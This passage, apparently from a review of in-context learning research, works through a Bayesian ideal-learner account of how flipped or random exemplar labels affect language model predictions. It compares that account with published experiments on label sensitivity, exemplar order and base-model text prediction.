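| 4 | 6,561 to 99 | 99% | 89% |

After two exemplars with flipped labels, the hypothesis that the task uses flipped labels is still slightly less probable than the hypothesis that it uses correct ones. After a third, it is much more probable. An ideal learner with a fairly strong prior for correct labels therefore switches hypotheses quickly if the errors are consistent.

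Equal numbers of correct and reversed labels cancel out. After eight of each, the odds are back at 1 to 99, and the learner is as sure of the normal rule as it was at the start. That is absurd, because a normal writer who makes 10% errors would almost never get eight labels out of sixteen wrong. The learner needs a further hypothesis, that the labels are coin tosses. Each label then has a probability of 0.5, whatever the review says:

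P(labels | coin tosses) / P(labels | normal) = 0.5¹⁶ / (0.9⁸ × 0.1⁸) ≈ 3,500

If the coin-toss hypothesis also started at 1 to 99 against "normal", it would now be favored by about 36 to 1. The learner should lose its confidence unless it started with odds of more than 3,500 to 1 against coin tosses.

### Error, intention or noise

These hypotheses correspond to three readings of a flawed set: the writer made mistakes, the writer meant the labels as they stand, or the labels mean nothing. The table shows which reading the ideal learner would favour after seeing sixteen exemplars, if it started with odds of 99 to 1 to 1.

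| Wrong labels out of 16 | Most probable reading | Probability of the gold label for the query | Most probable answer matches gold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The writer made mistakes | 90% | Yes |
| 6 | The writer made mistakes | 78% | Yes |
| 8 | The labels mean nothing | 51% | Yes |
| 10 | The labels mean nothing | 49% | No |
| 12 | The writer meant it | 24% | No |
| 16 | The writer meant it | 10% | No |

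With up to eight wrong labels, this learner is as accurate as a model that ignores the labels and always gives the gold label a probability of 90%, even though the learner goes from near certainty to a guess as the wrong labels increase. High accuracy after a few wrong labels therefore doesn't prove that a model recognised them as mistakes. The probabilities do differ between the two cases, so the rising entropy that Kossen and colleagues measured with random labels is informative.

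Over many draws, random labels do lower the learner's average accuracy, because some sets happen to contain at least four more wrong labels than correct ones, which is enough to reverse its answers. This happens in about 23% of sets of 16 exemplars and 40% of sets of 140. A learner that could judge every review correctly would therefore lose an average of about 23 points of accuracy with 16 exemplars and 40 with 140.

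The models in the original random-label experiment lost 0 to 5 points with sixteen exemplars, much less than this learner. LLaMa-2 70B lost 34.8 points on SST-2 with Kossen and colleagues' long prompts. The apparent close match to this learner proves little, because any learner with a fixed prior of this kind would approach a loss of 50 points as the prompt grew.

A stronger prior could explain small losses, but only up to a point. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain in classification when all sixteen labels were wrong, in a test where three of the five datasets had only two possible labels. Sixteen flipped labels multiply the odds by 9¹⁶, or nearly two quadrillion, so a learner that stayed with the normal rule would need an extremely strong prior. Alternatively, the learner might expect labels to be unreliable. With an expected error rate of 40% under both hypotheses, each flipped label would multiply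 the odds by only 1.5, and sixteen of them by about 660. A model that has learned to give labels little weight would then behave much like one that ignores them.

### Where models depart from the ideal

For the ideal learner, only the numbers of correct and reversed labels matter, not their order. Real models give extra weight to recent labels and recent input-label pairings, as earlier sections described. Even for the small models that Xie and colleagues trained on their artificial text, accuracy varied by 10 to 40 points when the same four exemplars appeared in different orders.

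Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested a related requirement, the martingale property. It states that a learner should not change its prediction, on average, by reading data it has made up itself. After two flipped exemplars, the learner in the example expects a reversed label with probability 0.46. Suppose it invents a third exemplar according to its own prediction. If the invented label is reversed, the probability rises to 0.80, and otherwise it falls to 0.17. The average is unchanged:

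0.46 × 0.80 + 0.54 × 0.17 ≈ 0.46

Falck and colleagues ran three experiments with artificial data on models from the Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 families. Over short stretches of generated data, the models' predictions did not drift, as Bayesian learning requires, but in some settings they drifted over longer stretches. The models' uncertainty also did not shrink with more data in the way Bayesian learning requires. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

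That conclusion concerns exact Bayesian learning. An approximate version of the account requires only that a model give more weight to a hypothesis when more exemplars support it, and a model could do that while failing both tests. But if the model's answer depends on the order of the exemplars, its probabilities don't reliably measure how well those exemplars support a hypothesis.

The ideal learner's prediction also plateaus, at 90%, because the learner always allows for 10% errors. However, it reaches the same level with gold and flipped labels, whereas the models that Kossen and colleagues tested stayed less certain with flipped ones. Pan and colleagues' results are also hard to reconcile with the example. In their tests, accuracy with random labels stayed roughly flat as the number of exemplars increased, while the ideal learner's losses would grow from 14 points with eight exemplars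 to 30 with thirty-two. Their datasets included harder tasks on which models had less accuracy to lose, so the difference may be smaller than it looks.

The account can also cover more than the choice of a task. Qiu and colleagues found that negated film reviews lowered accuracy even though their labels were correct. In their version of the account, each hypothesis includes what kind of input to expect, which features matter and how to treat distractors. Exemplars can then support the right task and still make a wrong assumption about the query more probable.

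### When the writer wants invalid solutions

Graders usually assume that the writer of a flawed prompt made mistakes. But Wang and colleagues point out that if the writer wanted invalid solutions, text-davinci-002 failed at its task, because it still tried to reason validly after seeing eight of them.

The exemplars arguably favour the interpretation that the writer wants invalid solutions. Suppose a careful writer produces an invalid solution one time in ten, and a writer who wants invalid solutions does so nine times in ten. Eight invalid solutions in a row then favour the deliberate writer by 9⁸, or about 43 million, to one. Seven of the eight arithmetic solutions also end with the correct answer, which a confused writer would rarely reach by accident.

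Yet the model's reasoning hardly changed. Wang and colleagues found that its solutions contained 43.9% of the necessary intermediate numbers after valid exemplars and 39.8% after invalid ones. This can be seen as robustness if the task is to solve the problems correctly, but as a failure to infer the task if it is to reason as the exemplars do.

The model may not have detected the errors. It may have detected them but had a very strong prior against documents made up of bad solutions. Or it may have been unable to write convincing invalid solutions. The experiment cannot distinguish these explanations. A follow-up could explicitly ask the model for invalid solutions. If it then produced convincing ones, that would show that it had the ability and that the exemplars alone had failed to convey the request.

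Wang and colleagues also suggest using experiments like theirs to measure roughly how much a model has already learned about a task before it is prompted. The less its performance drops when the exemplars are damaged, the more it had presumably learned beforehand. As with the label tests, this measure only makes sense for models that perform well with intact exemplars.

### Plausible text and correct answers

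All of this assumes that the model is trying to solve the writer's task. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, object to that assumption for base models, which have only been pretrained. Pretraining rewards a statistically likely continuation, whether or not it is correct. Even good textbooks include wrong answers on purpose and then explain the mistake. A base model could therefore answer a multiple-choice question with "C" and then explain why C is wrong, but a researcher who reads only the letter would record a reasoning error.

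Chan and colleagues illustrate this with two kinds of prompt:

- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Ann had lunch. Therefore," has the valid conclusion that Sam made dinner.
- "If Ann had lunch, then Sam made dinner. Sam made dinner. Therefore," does not allow the conclusion that Ann had lunch, because Sam might have made dinner anyway.

A simple copying procedure gives both the valid and the invalid conclusion. It picks the name that has appeared only once and repeats the words that followed it. The researchers gave 7,600 prompts of each kind to 13 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. Most models usually completed both kinds as the procedure would. The others also committed the fallacy, but tended to produce slightly garbled versions of the same conclusions. Chan and colleagues argue that the valid conclusions are a by-product of predicting text, so the invalid ones should not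 count as failed attempts at logic.

This matters for the label experiments, many of which used base models such as GPT-J and LLaMA. A base model that gives reversed labels after reversed exemplars has continued the text well, and its answers are wrong only by the researcher's grading. The objection does not apply in the same way to text-davinci-002, which had further training to follow instructions.

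Predicting plausible text can involve inferring the task. Reynolds and McDonell point out that anyone predicting how a human-written passage continues would have to model the writer's intentions. After sixteen correctly labeled reviews, a correct label is also the most plausible next word. The Bayesian account needs only this kind of prediction and does not assume that a model has a goal of answering correctly. Comparing gold with damaged exemplars is still a fair experiment because the model's training is the same in both conditions. However, a lower score shows that the exemplars changed the model's predictions, not that they damaged its ability.

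Chan and colleagues accept that exemplars could in principle make a base model attempt correct answers, but they doubt that this works reliably, since the model may copy only the format or the balance of labels. Their prompts contained no exemplars, so their experiment did not test this. They also left out instruction-tuned models, so they cannot show that further training removes the copying.

### Predicting when labels matter

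An account of task inference would be more useful if it could predict when wrong labels do harm. Zhao, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, attempt this with two questions: does the model recognise the task, and does the prompt contain an exemplar similar to the query? (This is a different Zhao from the one who studied label biases in film reviews.)

To measure recognition, they choose a word that names the task, such as "capital" for a prompt that pairs countries with capitals. They then apply the logit lens from the previous section to the hidden state at a label, and find the word's rank among all possible next words at each layer:

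peak inverse rank = highest value of 1/rank across all layers

In one prompt, "capital" ranked first, giving the maximum score of 1. When "foo" and "bar" replaced the city names, the score fell to 0. Zhao and colleagues used this measure to sort five datasets into recognised and unrecognised tasks, and tested eight models with up to 40 billion weights. To make an exemplar as similar to the query as possible, they included the query itself among the exemplars, with either a correct or an incorrect label.

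| | Similar exemplar in the prompt | No similar exemplar |
|---|---|---|
| Task recognised | The model uses its prior and the similar exemplar's label. If that label is wrong, small models tend to copy it and large ones to keep to their prior. | The model relies on its prior, and wrong labels do little harm. |
| Task not recognised | The model copies the similar exemplar's label, and larger models do so more often. | The exemplars don't help, and most models favour the label of the first one. |

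This could explain why model size has such inconsistent effects. A larger model may be better both at recognising a task and at finding a similar exemplar, so it can be less likely than a smaller model to copy a wrong label on one task and more likely on another. When nothing else helps, models prefer the first exemplar's label, although other experiments found a preference for the last one. Zhao and colleagues attribute the first preference to models' general tendency to attend to the start of a text.

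Some earlier results fit the scheme. TREC is one of the unrecognised tasks, and GPT-NeoX lost 31 points on it when the labels were shuffled. When Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to a TREC prompt, the score for the word "question" rose from nearly 0 to 0.083, putting it at rank 12. Accuracy with one exemplar also improved, which agrees with the finding that wrong labels matter less when the prompt states the task.

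Other results fit the scheme less well. SST-2 counts as a recognised task, yet random labels considerably lowered LLaMa-2 70B's accuracy on it. Similarity could explain this loss, since a prompt with over a hundred reviews probably contains some that resemble the query. But the scheme predicts little if researchers can use similarity to explain any unexpected loss afterwards, so they would need to fix a similarity threshold in advance. The scheme also does not obviously explain why text-davinci-002 followed flipped labels that contradicted its prior on familiar tasks, although the exemplars were not chosen to resemble the queries.
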